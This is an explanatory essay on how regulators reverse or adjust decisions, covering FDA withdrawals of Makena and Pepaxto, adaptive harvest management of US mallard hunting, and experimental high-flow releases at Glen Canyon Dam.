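In February 2011, the FDA approved Makena, a weekly hormone injection, for pregnant women who had previously given birth early. The agency based its approval on a trial of 463 women, in which those who received the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. Researchers had not designed the trial to test whether the babies were healthier.

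There were warnings about Makena from the start. FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) reports that in 2006 the agency's advisers voted 16 to 5 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate stand-in for the health of the baby. The agency accepted the measure later, after new research showed that babies born only a few weeks early also face higher risks. Also, 55% of the women on placebo had given birth early, while researchers planning the next trial expected 37%. Makena may have looked effective partly because the comparison group did unusually badly.

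The confirmatory trial ran from 2009 to 2018 and enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries. The FDA and the company had planned an international trial because they expected enrolment in the US to be difficult once the drug was on sale there. It was, and 61% of participants came from Russia and Ukraine.

| Outcome | Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Baby died or had a serious complication | 5.4% | 5.2% |
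| Birth before 37 weeks | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 11% | 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 5% | 5% |

The trial did not find the effect that had justified the approval. It couldn't rule out every benefit to babies, since its margin of error ran from about a third fewer bad outcomes to about 60% more. But none of the results trended in the drug's favour, and one of the FDA's advisers said she would have taken complaints about the trial's size more seriously if any had.

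Covis Pharma, the fifth owner of Makena, wanted to keep the drug on sale. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) sets out the company's case. Covis argued that the confirmatory trial had enrolled women at lower risk, and it questioned how Russian and Ukrainian clinics had dated the women's earlier pregnancies. The sale of Makena had helped to push the trial abroad, and Covis now used the foreign enrolment to discount the result. FDA statisticians checked whether the drug worked better in American women, Black women or women with a worse history of early birth, and found no sign that it did in any of these groups.

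The company also looked for a smaller market. It selected 87 high-risk women from the 1,708 and reported a benefit on a new measure, the time from entering the trial to delivery. An earlier attempt to define a high-risk group had relied partly on how many placebo patients gave birth early at each clinic. Choosing clinics this way favours the drug even if the drug does nothing, because it selects clinics where the placebo group happened to do badly.

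Medical organisations and groups representing minority women supported Covis. Black women in the United States are more likely to give birth early, and Makena was the only approved treatment, so these supporters said that withdrawing it would leave the women at greatest risk with nothing. But as one of the advisers also said, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." Unequal risk is a good reason to look for a treatment, but it doesn't make Makena effective.

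By the hearing in October 2022, Covis agreed with the FDA that the trial had not confirmed a benefit. The advisers voted 15 to 0 that it had not, and 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on sale during another study. The long dispute was therefore mostly about whether to withdraw the drug. Under the law, the FDA "may" withdraw a drug whose trial fails, so Covis could still argue that the agency shouldn't.

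Witten's dates show where the 30 months went. The company took two months to submit its case after the proposal of 5 October 2020. The FDA took another eight and a half months to grant a hearing. Preparing for it took 14 more, during which Witten had to settle disputes over documents, draft the questions and recruit committee members with the right expertise. The hearing lasted three days, and the final decision came five and a half months later. The agency had already waited nearly a year to propose withdrawal after its advisers first recommended it (Mezher 2020, *FDA seeks withdrawal of Makena, generics from market*).

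Covis wanted to keep selling Makena while it ran a new trial. The FDA estimated that the trial would take at least ten years, so women would have used the drug for 20 years or more without confirmation that it worked. The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone would volunteer for the trial. The committee's patient representative said that if Makena were on sale, she would "find a way to get it" rather than risk a placebo. Another member feared that women would avoid a drug the FDA had withdrawn. American recruitment collapsed after 2011, which is better evidence than either prediction and supports the FDA's position.

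In March 2023 Covis agreed to withdraw Makena but asked for time to let patients finish treatment and to use up the stock. The FDA refused, BioPharma Dive reports, and ended the approval on 6 April with immediate effect. The order also covered eight applications for generic copies, according to the FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023).

Some women could still get the drug. According to FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*, doctors might use the stock they already had, and pharmacies may make up the active ingredient to order under certain conditions. The agency doesn't review these preparations for safety or quality before patients take them.

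### Pepaxto: seven months, or nearly three years

The FDA approved Pepaxto on 26 February 2021 for people whose myeloma had come back after at least four treatments. The evidence came from 97 patients, with no comparison group, and the cancer responded in just under a quarter of them. Ten weeks later, the company, Oncopeptides, sent the agency the first results of the confirmatory trial, a randomised comparison of 495 people. If the FDA had waited for those results, it could have used them in its decision.

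In that trial, patients on Pepaxto lived a median of 19.7 months, against 25.0 months for those on an existing drug, according to the FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide)* (2024). The result was alarming for a drug that was supposed to help, although it doesn't prove that Pepaxto shortens lives, since the margin of error ran from a 15% lower risk of death to a 44% higher one. The FDA thought that damage to patients' bone marrow might have made it harder to give them other treatments afterwards.

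Oncopeptides argued that the trial had succeeded on its main measure, the time before the cancer progressed. Under the analysis plan agreed in advance, Pepaxto's two-month advantage narrowly missed statistical significance. The company then reclassified 29 patients in the comparison group as having progressed, which made the result significant. When the FDA reanalyzed the data, the result was significant under the company's rules but not under the FDA's. The gain exceeded two months in none of the analyses, and survival was still worse with Pepaxto.

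On 22 October 2021, six days before the advisers were due to discuss Pepaxto, the company asked the FDA to withdraw its approval and stopped selling the drug. The agency cancelled the meeting. In January 2022 the company changed its mind, so the FDA had to schedule another meeting, and that September the advisers voted 14 to 2 that the drug's benefits didn't outweigh its risks. The FDA formally proposed withdrawing the approval ten months after the vote.

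This was the first case under the faster procedure that Congress created in 2022. Makena's case was already in progress, so it had to finish under the old rules. The new procedure replaced the public hearing with a written appeal and a meeting, and the FDA didn't need to convene its advisers again. Peter Marks, the official who heard the appeal, met both sides in October 2023 and ended the approval on 23 February 2024.

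| Drug | Trial results available | Months until the FDA proposed withdrawal | Further months until approval ended | On sale in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin, for breast cancer | November 2009 | 13 | 11 | Yes |
| Makena | By November 2019 | At least 11 | 30 | Yes |
| Pepaxto | May 2021 | 26 | 7 | Until October 2021 |

The new procedure shortened only the last stage, the appeal, and not the year or two that an agency can wait before proposing a withdrawal. Pepaxto took almost 34 months to go from trial result to withdrawal, ten more than Avastin had under the old rules. Part of the delay came from the company changing its mind, and the FDA had less reason to hurry once sales had stopped.

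Regulators can also reach different conclusions about the same drug. The American decision didn't affect Pepaxto's authorisation in the European Union, according to OncLive.

### Leaving without a hearing

The drug company GSK moved much faster with Blenrep, another myeloma treatment, announcing its withdrawal from the American market 15 days after reporting that the confirmatory trial had failed. Pfizer had also withdrawn a cancer drug, Mylotarg, at the FDA's request after a failed trial. Karst questions how voluntary such withdrawals are when the regulator has asked for them, but they avoid a hearing.

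A company with many other products can give up one drug more easily than a small company that depends on it. That may help explain why GSK withdrew its drug voluntarily and Oncopeptides resisted, though Genentech also had other products and still fought withdrawal for 11 months. A voluntary withdrawal can also fail if the company changes its mind, as Oncopeptides did when it took back its request to the FDA.

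Midodrine, a drug for low blood pressure on standing, is at the other extreme. It received accelerated approval in 1996. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in August 2010 and received a request for a hearing. Fifteen months later, Karst reported, the FDA seemed to have put off scheduling one and had instead invited comments on how to run the missing trials. In 2022 Covis cited midodrine, along with the cancer drug Iressa, as a precedent for keeping Makena on sale. The FDA answered that the cases were different. Even if they were, each failed drug the agency leaves on the market is a precedent the next company can cite.

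### Drugs that stayed, and one that insurers stopped

Ocaliva, a treatment for a rare liver disease, stayed on sale after the FDA's advisers voted against it on the question of its benefits. It left the American market only in 2025, because of safety concerns.

Two drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy have lasted longer. The disease destroys boys' muscles and eventually kills them, and there are few other treatments. Sarepta Therapeutics has sold one of the drugs, Exondys 51, under accelerated approval since 2016 without supplying the required confirmation that it benefits patients. A drug is easier to keep on the market when this evidence is missing than when it is negative, because supporters can say that the drug may still turn out to work. The law lets the FDA act when a company is late, but the agency would have to take away a treatment that nobody has shown to be useless.

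Sarepta's other drug, Elevidys, is a gene therapy priced at $3.2 million per patient that received accelerated approval in 2023. Its trial then missed the main endpoint, which could have started a withdrawal, but the FDA gave it full approval. After patients died, the company halted shipments within weeks, and it later resumed them only for boys who can still walk.

Medicare took the decisive step against Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. The FDA approved it in June 2021, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues recall that three of the agency's advisers resigned over the decision. The drug initially cost $56,000 a year. Most people with Alzheimer's are old enough for Medicare, which decided in 2022 to cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Few patients outside trials could afford it. Biogen abandoned Aduhelm in 2024, so the FDA never had to order its withdrawal.

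Medicare only had to decline to pay for Aduhelm until somebody showed that it worked, which put the burden of proof on the company. The approval still stood, but it was worth very little. But Biogen also ended the confirmatory trial, so patients never got a clear answer about whether the drug helped. A payer that wants to be cautious and still get an answer has to make sure that somebody finishes the trial.

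### What speeds a withdrawal up

A clear trial result does not ensure a quick withdrawal. Makena's result was the clearest of the three contested cases, with almost identical outcomes in both groups, and the company conceded the main point. Yet its withdrawal took the longest. Evidence of harm seems to lead to faster action. Oncopeptides stopped selling Pepaxto less than six months after the survival figures arrived, and safety concerns ended sales of Ocaliva and interrupted those of Elevidys. Makena had known risks, including blood clots, but the trial raised no new safety concerns. An ineffective drug can stay on sale for years because nobody can identify a particular patient it has injured.

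The right to a hearing explains much, but not all, of Makena's delay. Avastin's maker used the same right, and the process took 11 months. The FDA could have granted Covis its hearing sooner without any change in the law. Hearings also have some value, since the Makena hearing forced the agency to test the claims about high-risk women in public instead of dismissing them.

The effect of patient campaigns is harder to judge. They didn't save Avastin or Makena, though they may have made officials slower to start withdrawals. The lack of an alternative probably matters more, because officials must then choose between a doubtful treatment and none. This was the strongest argument for keeping Makena, and it is stronger still for Duchenne drugs. Myeloma patients, by contrast, had several other drugs, and a specialist interviewed by OncLive expected Pepaxto's withdrawal to make little difference.

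When a drug has other approved uses, withdrawing one is easier to accept but less complete. Avastin's other uses reduced Genentech's loss and left doctors free to keep prescribing it.

### Patients who have already been treated

Withdrawing approval can't bring back a woman who died from a side effect of Avastin. Median survival in the Pepaxto trial was about two years in either group, so even a few months on Pepaxto instead of a better drug took up a large part of a myeloma patient's remaining time.

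Neither the women who took Makena nor the children they were carrying can reverse their exposure. One study reported more cancer among people whose mothers had received the drug's active ingredient during pregnancy. The study had limitations, and the FDA treated the finding as uncertain. Witten records that speakers at the hearing compared Makena with DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women for decades before its harms became clear. If Makena causes similar harm, it could appear long after the last injection.

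But a pregnant woman could at least stop taking Makena halfway through. Elevidys is a single infusion, in which a modified virus carries a gene into the patient's muscle cells. Doctors can treat the side effects, but they cannot remove the gene. The infusion also usually leaves the patient with antibodies against the virus, which may rule out a better gene therapy later if it uses a similar virus.

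Withdrawing Elevidys, a one-time therapy, would protect only the boys who hadn't yet received it. With a daily pill, a slow withdrawal means some extra months of treatment for current patients, who can stop as soon as they hear bad news. With a one-time therapy, the only way to keep approval reversible is to limit how many people receive the treatment before the evidence arrives.

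## Adaptive management and the regulation of duck hunting

For decades, permission to hunt ducks in the United States expired after every season, unlike the country's drug approvals, which continue until somebody ends them. The Fish and Wildlife Service, a federal agency, had to issue new rules before anyone could legally hunt again. Since 1995 the Service has also used these yearly decisions to learn how hunting affects the number of ducks. Its method is adaptive management, in which managers act on a natural system, monitor it, compare the result with their predictions and adjust the next action.

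The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues introduced adaptive management in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). They thought it was a mistake to study a project's effects only once, before approving it, because nobody understands an ecosystem well enough to predict how it will respond. Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist who had worked with Holling, developed the mathematics in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). In his version, managers start with several competing models of the system. They choose an action partly for what they can learn from it, record what each model predicts, and measure what happens. They then put more trust in the models that predicted well and use them to choose the next action.

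Suppose fish are scarce on a group of reefs, and the managers don't know whether to blame overfishing or dirty water. Under active adaptive management, they would close some reefs to fishing and leave similar ones open, even if this reduced the catch, because comparing the reefs would help show which explanation was right. Under passive adaptive management, they would set whatever catch limit looked best on the current evidence and learn from the result. Managers using trial and error would also change the limit if the fish declined, but they wouldn't have written down what each explanation predicted. They might cut the limit after a decline caused by dirty water and never learn that the water was to blame.

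### From duck count to hunting season

Mallards are a large part of the American duck harvest, and managers have long treated them as a guide to the state of other species. The Service bases the general duck season in the central United States on the mallards that breed in the middle of the continent. Each spring, crews fly over the breeding grounds and count the ducks and the ponds, because water on the prairies affects how many young the ducks raise. Biologists also put numbered bands on some birds before the season. When hunters report the bands, the Service can estimate what share of the population they shot.

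The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2022 Hunting Season* (2021) describes the four models that the programme used for mallards. The models combine two possible answers to each of two questions on which biologists disagree. The first is whether hunting deaths are additive, meaning they come on top of natural deaths, or compensatory, meaning fewer ducks die of other causes after hunters have shot some, so total deaths rise by less. The second is how strongly reproduction depends on density. If the dependence is strong, ducks raise many more young when there are fewer of them, and the population recovers quickly from hunting. If it is weak, the population recovers slowly. Hunting warrants the most caution under the model with additive deaths and weak density dependence.

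The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service chooses among only four types of season. The table shows the limits for the Mississippi Flyway, one of four migration routes the government uses to organise hunting. The limits come from the Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2025 Hunting Season* (2024).

| Season type | Days | Ducks per hunter per day | Mallards among them | Expected share of adult male mallards shot |
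|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9% |
| Restrictive | 30 | 3 | 2 | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 | 6 | 4 | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 | 6 | 4 | 11.1% |

The first row is above zero because Canadians would still hunt the same birds. The short menu makes the results easier to interpret, since the Service couldn't predict the harvest well if it set new limits every year. A computer program calculates which type of season should give the largest total harvest over the long term. That goal gives the ducks some protection, because hunters can't shoot birds in later decades if too few survive to breed.

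Under the four-model system, the program also needed to know how far to trust each model. The Service expressed this as a weight, which is a probability. After each survey, it multiplied a model's old weight by the likelihood of the survey result under that model, then rescaled the weights so that they summed to one:

new weight of A = (old weight of A × likelihood under A) ÷ (sum of the same product for every model)

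In an invented example, two models each start with a weight of 0.5. Model A predicts 8.0 million birds and model B predicts 9.0 million, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 million. The crews count 8.2 million. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−*z*²/2), where *z* is the distance between the count and the prediction in standard deviations.

- For model A, *z* = (8.2 − 8.0) ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which gives 0.923.
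- For model B, *z* = (8.2 − 9.0) ÷ 0.5 = −1.6, which gives 0.278.

The new weight of A is (0.5 × 0.923) ÷ (0.5 × 0.923 + 0.5 × 0.278), or about 0.77. The weight of B falls to 0.23.

This rule only compares the models with each other. If the crews had counted 11 million birds, the count would have been six standard deviations from A's prediction and four from B's. Both predictions would have been badly wrong, but B's weight would have risen above 0.999. A model can therefore have a high weight and still predict badly, as long as its rivals predict worse.

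### What the surveys have taught

All four models had equal weights in 1995, and the weights changed little until every model underestimated the change in the population from 1998 to 1999. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service suspected that all four might be missing something important. In 2002 it corrected the models for bias and changed its updating procedure (*Adaptive Harvest Management*, 2002).

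By the following year, weak density dependence had 91% of the weight and additive mortality had 58%, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2003). In 2007 the Service put them at 90% and 60%. The 2019 survey raised them to more than 99% and 72%. The pandemic then stopped most of the survey flights for two years, so the Service used predictions instead of counts and left the weights unchanged.

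The evidence has moved towards the more cautious models. The question about reproduction looks almost settled, at least between the two versions being compared. But on whether hunting deaths are additive, 24 years of surveys moved the odds from even to only about 2.6 to 1, less than the single count in the invented example, which moved them to 3.3 to 1.

Part of the reason is probably that hunting has varied so little. The Service chooses a season for its harvest and learns from whatever follows, which is the passive form of adaptive management. As of its report for the 2025 season, it still had no experience with moderate or restrictive seasons. To tell additive deaths from compensatory ones, researchers would want to compare years of heavy and light hunting, but there have been no years of light hunting. The Service would learn much more from a restrictive season, which would roughly halve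 the share of mallards shot, but it would also halve the number of hunting days in the Mississippi Flyway.

The programme has been better at correcting narrower predictions. In 2002 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service allowed seasons to start about a week earlier and end about a week later. It expected this to raise the harvest rate of mallards by about 15%, but after two decades the estimate is about 4%. The Service still strongly cautions that a reliable answer would need an experiment with controls and random assignment.

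The Service approved a replacement for the four models in 2020, and the report for the 2025 season uses one integrated model that estimates how strongly hunting affects survival and how strongly crowding affects reproduction. The Service now uses each year's data to adjust those estimates instead of shifting weight between fixed theories. This is sensible because the truth may lie between "additive" and "compensatory".

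The goal has also changed. In the 2021 report, the program counted harvest as less valuable if it would leave the population below 8.5 million mallards. By 2024 the program had dropped that penalty and aimed only to maximize long-term harvest. The Service had described the older goal as the more conservative of the two. Managers can use surveys to find out which model predicts best, but not to decide how many ducks a country should want.

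### A trigger that has always given the same answer

Each year the program produces an unusually precise set of triggers, in a table that matches every combination of mallard and pond numbers to a type of season. After a liberal season in 2024, the table for 2025 prescribed another if there were at least 6 million mallards, no matter how few ponds there were. With 5 million mallards, it prescribed a restrictive season at 4.5 million ponds or fewer, a moderate one at around 5 million and a liberal one at 5.5 million or more. With 3 million mallards or fewer, it prescribed a closed season. The crews had counted 6.61 million mallards, so the season was liberal.

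According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), neither the agency nor the state representatives who advise it have recommended departing from the table's result for general duck seasons since 1995. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they have not yet had to cut the season in half to follow the table. An official quoted by the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission says that seasons have been liberal throughout, whether counts were high or low.

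The states and the Service have also changed the number of mallards below which the table may prescribe a closed season. In 2003, at the states' request, the Service ruled out closures while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. When it stopped counting Alaskan birds in this population in 2008, it first proposed lowering the threshold to 5.25 million. Simulations showed that closures would become 70% more frequent at that level, so it chose 4.75 million. The Service explains that this kept the expected performance the same as before, which is a reasonable defence. But how often seasons close still depends heavily on a technical choice that few hunters or conservationists would notice.

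The first real test may come soon. The hunting website HuntingLife reports a 2026 count of 5.9 million mallards, 26% below the long-term average, though that count covers a somewhat different area from the table's, so the two aren't directly comparable. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* still predicts liberal seasons everywhere in 2027–28, and the organization's scientists blame the decline more on drought and lost wetlands than on hunting. Under the 2025 table, however, 5.5 million mallards would mean a moderate season instead of a liberal one if there were 4 million ponds or slightly fewer.

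Any restriction would also take effect late. The Service used to set the rules for each autumn's season after that year's spring survey. It now sets them a year ahead, so the counts in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) inform the season that begins in autumn 2027. This gives states more time to plan, and the Service's simulations suggest that the delay does little harm on average. It would do more harm if the population suddenly collapsed, but the Service can then impose stricter limits than the table requires. Looser limits require a formal change to the rules.

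### How often anyone completes the cycle

Few adaptive management programmes have got as far as the duck surveys. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), Walters reviewed more than 100 attempts. Most had failed in that nobody ever carried out an experimental management plan, and most of the few experiments that did go ahead had serious monitoring problems. He attributed these problems to too little money for monitoring, decision-makers who wouldn't admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the work of leading a programme.

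Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, searched the scientific literature on biodiversity and ecosystems more systematically. They found 1,336 articles that used the term "adaptive management", but researchers claimed to put the method into practice in only 61 of them. Those 61 articles described 54 projects. Most of the projects were short, and 13 had published monitoring data. They conclude that researchers overuse the term, though a small and growing number of projects apply the method well.

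The two reviews use different tests. Walters looked for deliberate experiments, and by that standard the passive duck programme wouldn't count as a success either. Westgate and colleagues required published data, so they would have missed an agency that learned from its monitoring without writing a paper. Neither figure is a failure rate for adaptive management in general. But later research on campaigns against invasive mammals also found that most projects claiming to use the method fell short. They set objectives, acted and counted the animals, but didn't use models to forecast the results, which makes them hard to tell from trial and error.

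The duck programme has advantages that most of these projects lack. Some of its surveys go back to 1955, and the Service had to make a decision every year whether or not anyone wanted to learn from it.

### When "we will adjust" replaces a commitment

The American law professors J. B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman made a harsher criticism in *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (2010). They argued that agencies often practise a diluted version of adaptive management, which they called "a/m-lite". An agency approves a project now and promises to monitor it and adjust later, which lets it avoid committing to any particular protection. If the monitoring finds harm, the agency is not obliged to act.

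A federal judge in California had ruled on such a plan in 2007, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne*. The case concerned the delta smelt, a small threatened fish, and the pumps that send water from its habitat to farms and cities. The plan had numerical triggers, but crossing one only led to a meeting where a working group could recommend changes to the pumping. Nobody was required to make them. The judge found that the plan gave no reasonable certainty of protecting the fish.

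The Fish and Wildlife Service, which runs the duck programme, also decided to remove Yellowstone's grizzly bears from the list of threatened species. A federal appeals court reviewed that decision in *Greater Yellowstone Coalition v. Servheen* (2011). One of the bears' foods, the seeds of the whitebark pine, was becoming scarce, and nobody knew how badly this would affect the bears. The court held that the Service couldn't resolve that uncertainty simply by invoking adaptive management.

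Courts do accept some flexible plans. In *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2010), another appeals court accepted one for gas drilling in Wyoming and called adjustable measures a responsible answer to uncertain effects. Practitioners similarly reply to the lawyers that an agency that has to fix every measure in advance does so when it knows least. Westgate and colleagues add that scientists should explain the risks of not using adaptive management, since a rigid plan can also do damage.

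Both sides are right about different plans, and the duck programme suggests a way to satisfy them. The Service doesn't promise a particular season years ahead, but it publishes the rule it will use to choose one. An agency managing the smelt could likewise have left the amount of pumping open while committing to a specific cut at a specific trigger. This is harder for a unique project with no past surveys, because nobody can yet justify a number. Even then, the agency could commit to stopping the work if it hasn't produced the data by a given date.

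### Why a season is easier to change than a dam

Shortening a hunting season doesn't require dismantling anything. Hunters keep their guns and boats and can use them again when the limits relax. Businesses would lose some trade, and migratory bird hunting, which includes duck hunting, generates about $2.7 billion a year in economic activity. But the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service finds that annual changes in limits don't affect how many people take part. Killing a duck is irreversible, but the survivors breed every spring, so the population can recover from a mistake as long as it hasn't fallen too far.

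A built structure lacks this flexibility. At Glen Canyon Dam, operators can vary how much water they release, but removing the dam would be a far larger undertaking. An agency can therefore run an adaptive programme for decades without ever having a practical way to reverse the original decision.

The yearly expiry helped too, because officials had to issue new rules anyway and could add a stricter limit with little extra work. It was also a burden, because the Service had to publish at least four documents a year. From 2018 to 2025, it finished an average of seven days before the season opened.

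In August 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service replaced the yearly rules with a memorandum that normally lasts three years. The first covers the seasons from 2026–27 to 2028–29, according to the Service's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026). The Service will still count the ducks and consult the table every year, and it has committed to updating the memorandum early if the table calls for a change. But if officials do nothing, hunting now continues on the existing terms until the memorandum runs out. This will matter most if the table calls for a shorter season while a memorandum allowing a liberal one still has a year or two to run.

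## Glen Canyon Dam: running a river as an experiment

Glen Canyon Dam, completed in 1963, stands on the Colorado River in northern Arizona, just upstream of the Grand Canyon. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dam, can change its water releases from hour to hour. Since 1996 the government has used this control to run river experiments that operators can end within days, including artificial floods to rebuild beaches and pulses of cold water to stop an invasive fish from breeding.

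Some environmental groups have argued for decades that the dam should be removed. Grist's *As the Colorado River shrinks, calls to drain Lake Powell grow* gives the usual answer, that removing it would cost too much and end its power generation. Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam, also stores water for farms and for cities as far away as Los Angeles, and seven states compete for that water. The experiments therefore leave the dam in place and vary only what it releases.

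### What the dam changed downstream

Before the dam, melting snow sent a flood through the Grand Canyon every spring. The floods lifted sand off the riverbed and dropped it along the banks as sandbars. Rafters camp on these, fish use the sheltered water beside them, and wind carries some of the sand up to dunes and archaeological sites. The dam ended the spring floods and cut off most of the sand, which now settles in Lake Powell. The remaining supply is less than 5% of what it was, according to preliminary results from the US Geological Survey (Topping, Grams and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of LTEMP sand management*). Much of the remaining sand comes from the Paria River, which joins the Colorado a short way below the dam.

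The dam also changed the river's temperature. The river used to be warm in summer and close to freezing in winter. When the lake is full, the dam's turbines draw water from far below the surface, so for decades they released cold water all year. As drought lowers the lake, the warm surface layer gets closer to the intakes. This warms the river again, but it also lets fish from the lake pass through the turbines.

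Operators also release more water when people use more electricity, so the river rises and falls during the day. Midges lay their eggs at the waterline, and the eggs dry out if the water drops. In the summers of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022, the Bureau of Reclamation kept the flow steady at weekends to help the eggs survive. According to its *Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan*, the steady flows in the first three summers may have increased caddisflies and algae, and anglers caught more trout. But midges did not become more common. Scientists had predicted an increase, so they learned something from the failure.

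### Who advises and who decides

Federal agencies began studying the dam's downstream effects in 1982. Ten years later Congress passed the Grand Canyon Protection Act, which requires the Secretary of the Interior to run the dam so that it protects and improves the canyon's natural and cultural resources and visitors' use of it. In doing so, the Secretary must also comply with the agreements, treaty and court decree that divide up the river's water. In practice, these limits leave the Secretary much more freedom over when water flows through the canyon than over how much each state receives.

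An environmental study finished in 1995 found that the effects of different releases were still very uncertain. In October 1996, the Secretary signed the decision that led to the present programme, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program*. An advisory body, the Adaptive Management Work Group, first met in September 1997. A science centre run by the Geological Survey does most of the monitoring and research.

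The advisory group's charter, which appears in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Work Group Meeting* (2026), gives votes to six tribes, seven states, two environmental groups, two recreation groups, two buyers of the dam's power, Arizona's wildlife agency and the federal agency that sells the power. Four Interior Department agencies attend without a vote. The group can only advise the Secretary of the Interior, who makes the decisions.

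The advisory group's charter expires two years after the department files it, so the current one will end in September 2027 unless the department renews it. The dam needs no such renewal to keep generating power, so if officials did nothing, the group would disappear and the ordinary releases would continue.

### How a high-flow experiment works

A high-flow experiment begins when storms wash sand down the Paria River into the Colorado. Scientists measure how much sand arrives and how much of it the Colorado carries away, then use a model to work out whether enough remains in Marble Canyon, the stretch below the Paria, to supply a flood of a given size.

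Under the original rules, sand that arrived between July and November counted towards a flood that autumn. Since 2024 the count has run for a full year from 1 July, so sand from a summer storm can also count towards a flood the following spring. Reaching the required amount of sand only allows officials to consider a flood. A technical team from federal agencies and the states then checks the condition of the river, the fish and the power system, and makes a recommendation. The government invites tribes to consult, and the Interior Department decides.

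If the answer is yes, operators open the river outlet works, a set of tubes about 100 feet below the turbine intakes. These let the dam release far more water than the turbines can pass. In April 2023 the flow reached 39,500 cubic feet a second, or about 1,100 cubic metres, during a three-day experiment. Fast water picks up sand from the bed and carries it into eddies along the banks, where the current slows and the sand settles. When operators reduce the flow, the water level drops and exposes the new sandbar.

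Ordinary releases then wear the sandbar away, so the flood has to be repeated. Water that goes through the tubes generates no electricity, so utilities have to buy replacement power. The flood doesn't use extra water over the year, because operators release less at other times.

### What the floods have achieved

The programme's early plans assumed that sand from the tributaries would build up on the riverbed for years, ready for an occasional flood. *Recent sediment studies refute Glen Canyon Dam hypothesis* (Rubin, Topping and colleagues, 2002) reported that ordinary releases were instead carrying much of the new sand away within months, so a flood had to come soon after new sand arrived.

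Officials ran a flood on that principle in 2004, and the sandbars grew in the upper half of Marble Canyon. Two years later, scientists concluded that one flood rarely has enough sand to restore every sandbar, but that frequent short floods after each large delivery of sand might spread the gains downstream (quoted in Geological Survey slides published by the Bureau of Reclamation, 2026). In 2012 the government adopted a standing protocol to test this.

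| Period | How officials decided | High flows | Effect on sandbars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2008 | Case by case | 1996, 2004, 2008 | Gains in upper Marble Canyon in 2004 |
| 2012–2016 | Standing protocol; acted on 4 of 5 sand triggers | November 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2016 | Gains generally outweighed erosion between floods |
| 2017–2025 | New 20-year plan; acted on 2 of 5 sand triggers | November 2018, April 2023 | Erosion generally outweighed gains |

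Topping and colleagues reported the results for the last two periods. In upper Marble Canyon, the sandbars grew in three of the five years under the protocol but in only two of the next eight. Farther downstream, in one part of the Grand Canyon, they grew in three of the first five years and one of the next eight, and ended the second period smaller.

These comparisons don't prove that frequent floods made the difference, because there is no second Grand Canyon to serve as a control and the amount of water released between floods also varied. But measurements of the floods themselves support the idea. About 60% of monitored sites gained sand during a flood, and only about 10% had a net loss. The floods build sandbars, but there have been too few floods to keep up with the erosion.

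From 2017 the amount of sand stored in the river rose in three of the five stretches that scientists monitor, while the sandbars shrank in three of the five, so a shortage of sand isn't the current problem. Managers can't save all of this sand for a better year, because as it builds up, the sand on the bed becomes finer and the river carries more of it away.

Topping and colleagues describe the period since 2017 as "Not following the experimental design". The scientists wanted to learn what repeated floods would do, and two floods in nine years are too few for that. Most of the programmes that Walters reviewed never got as far as an experiment. Glen Canyon has a better record, but the government ran the experiment for five years, got promising results, and then mostly stopped.

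### Sand but no flood in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025 there was enough sand for another flood, but the Bureau of Reclamation decided against one. It said this was largely because the government shutdown had restricted staffing, so the agencies couldn't properly monitor the experiment.

That is a good reason to postpone a flood run mainly for research, but a weaker one if the purpose is to rebuild beaches, because a flood deposits sand whether or not anyone measures it. By then officials had run nine high flows and knew roughly what another would do. They would have lost some data by going ahead, but the sandbars kept eroding while they waited.

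In February 2026, Topping and colleagues expected the sand trigger to be met comfortably in the spring. The Paria had supplied between 860,000 and 1.1 million metric tons of sand since July 2024, and more than 330,000 tons of it was still in Marble Canyon. By May the programme's planning team was considering a flood of 32,400 cubic feet a second for 12 hours on 23 June. The team was split, with some members worried about running two experiments at once and about how little water there was for the rest of the summer.

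Those details come from minutes marked as AI-produced and possibly containing errors, although the advisory group later approved them. If the figures are right, the flood would have used about 32,000 acre-feet of water (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). That was about half a percent of the 6 million acre-feet that Reclamation planned to release over the year, and it would have come out of that total. The difficulties were fitting the flood into a low summer flow and losing electricity generation.

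No experimental flood took place that spring or summer, but heavy rain in October had part of the same effect. KJZZ's *Heavy rain boosts Colorado River in Grand Canyon to highest water level* (2026) reports a flow of at least 21,000 cubic feet a second, the highest since the April 2023 experiment but only about half as large. Some people watching the river online thought it was more than twice as high as it was, because debris from an earlier mudslide had dammed part of the channel and water was pooling beside a popular gauge. The misleading reading could have set off a trigger tied to that gauge.

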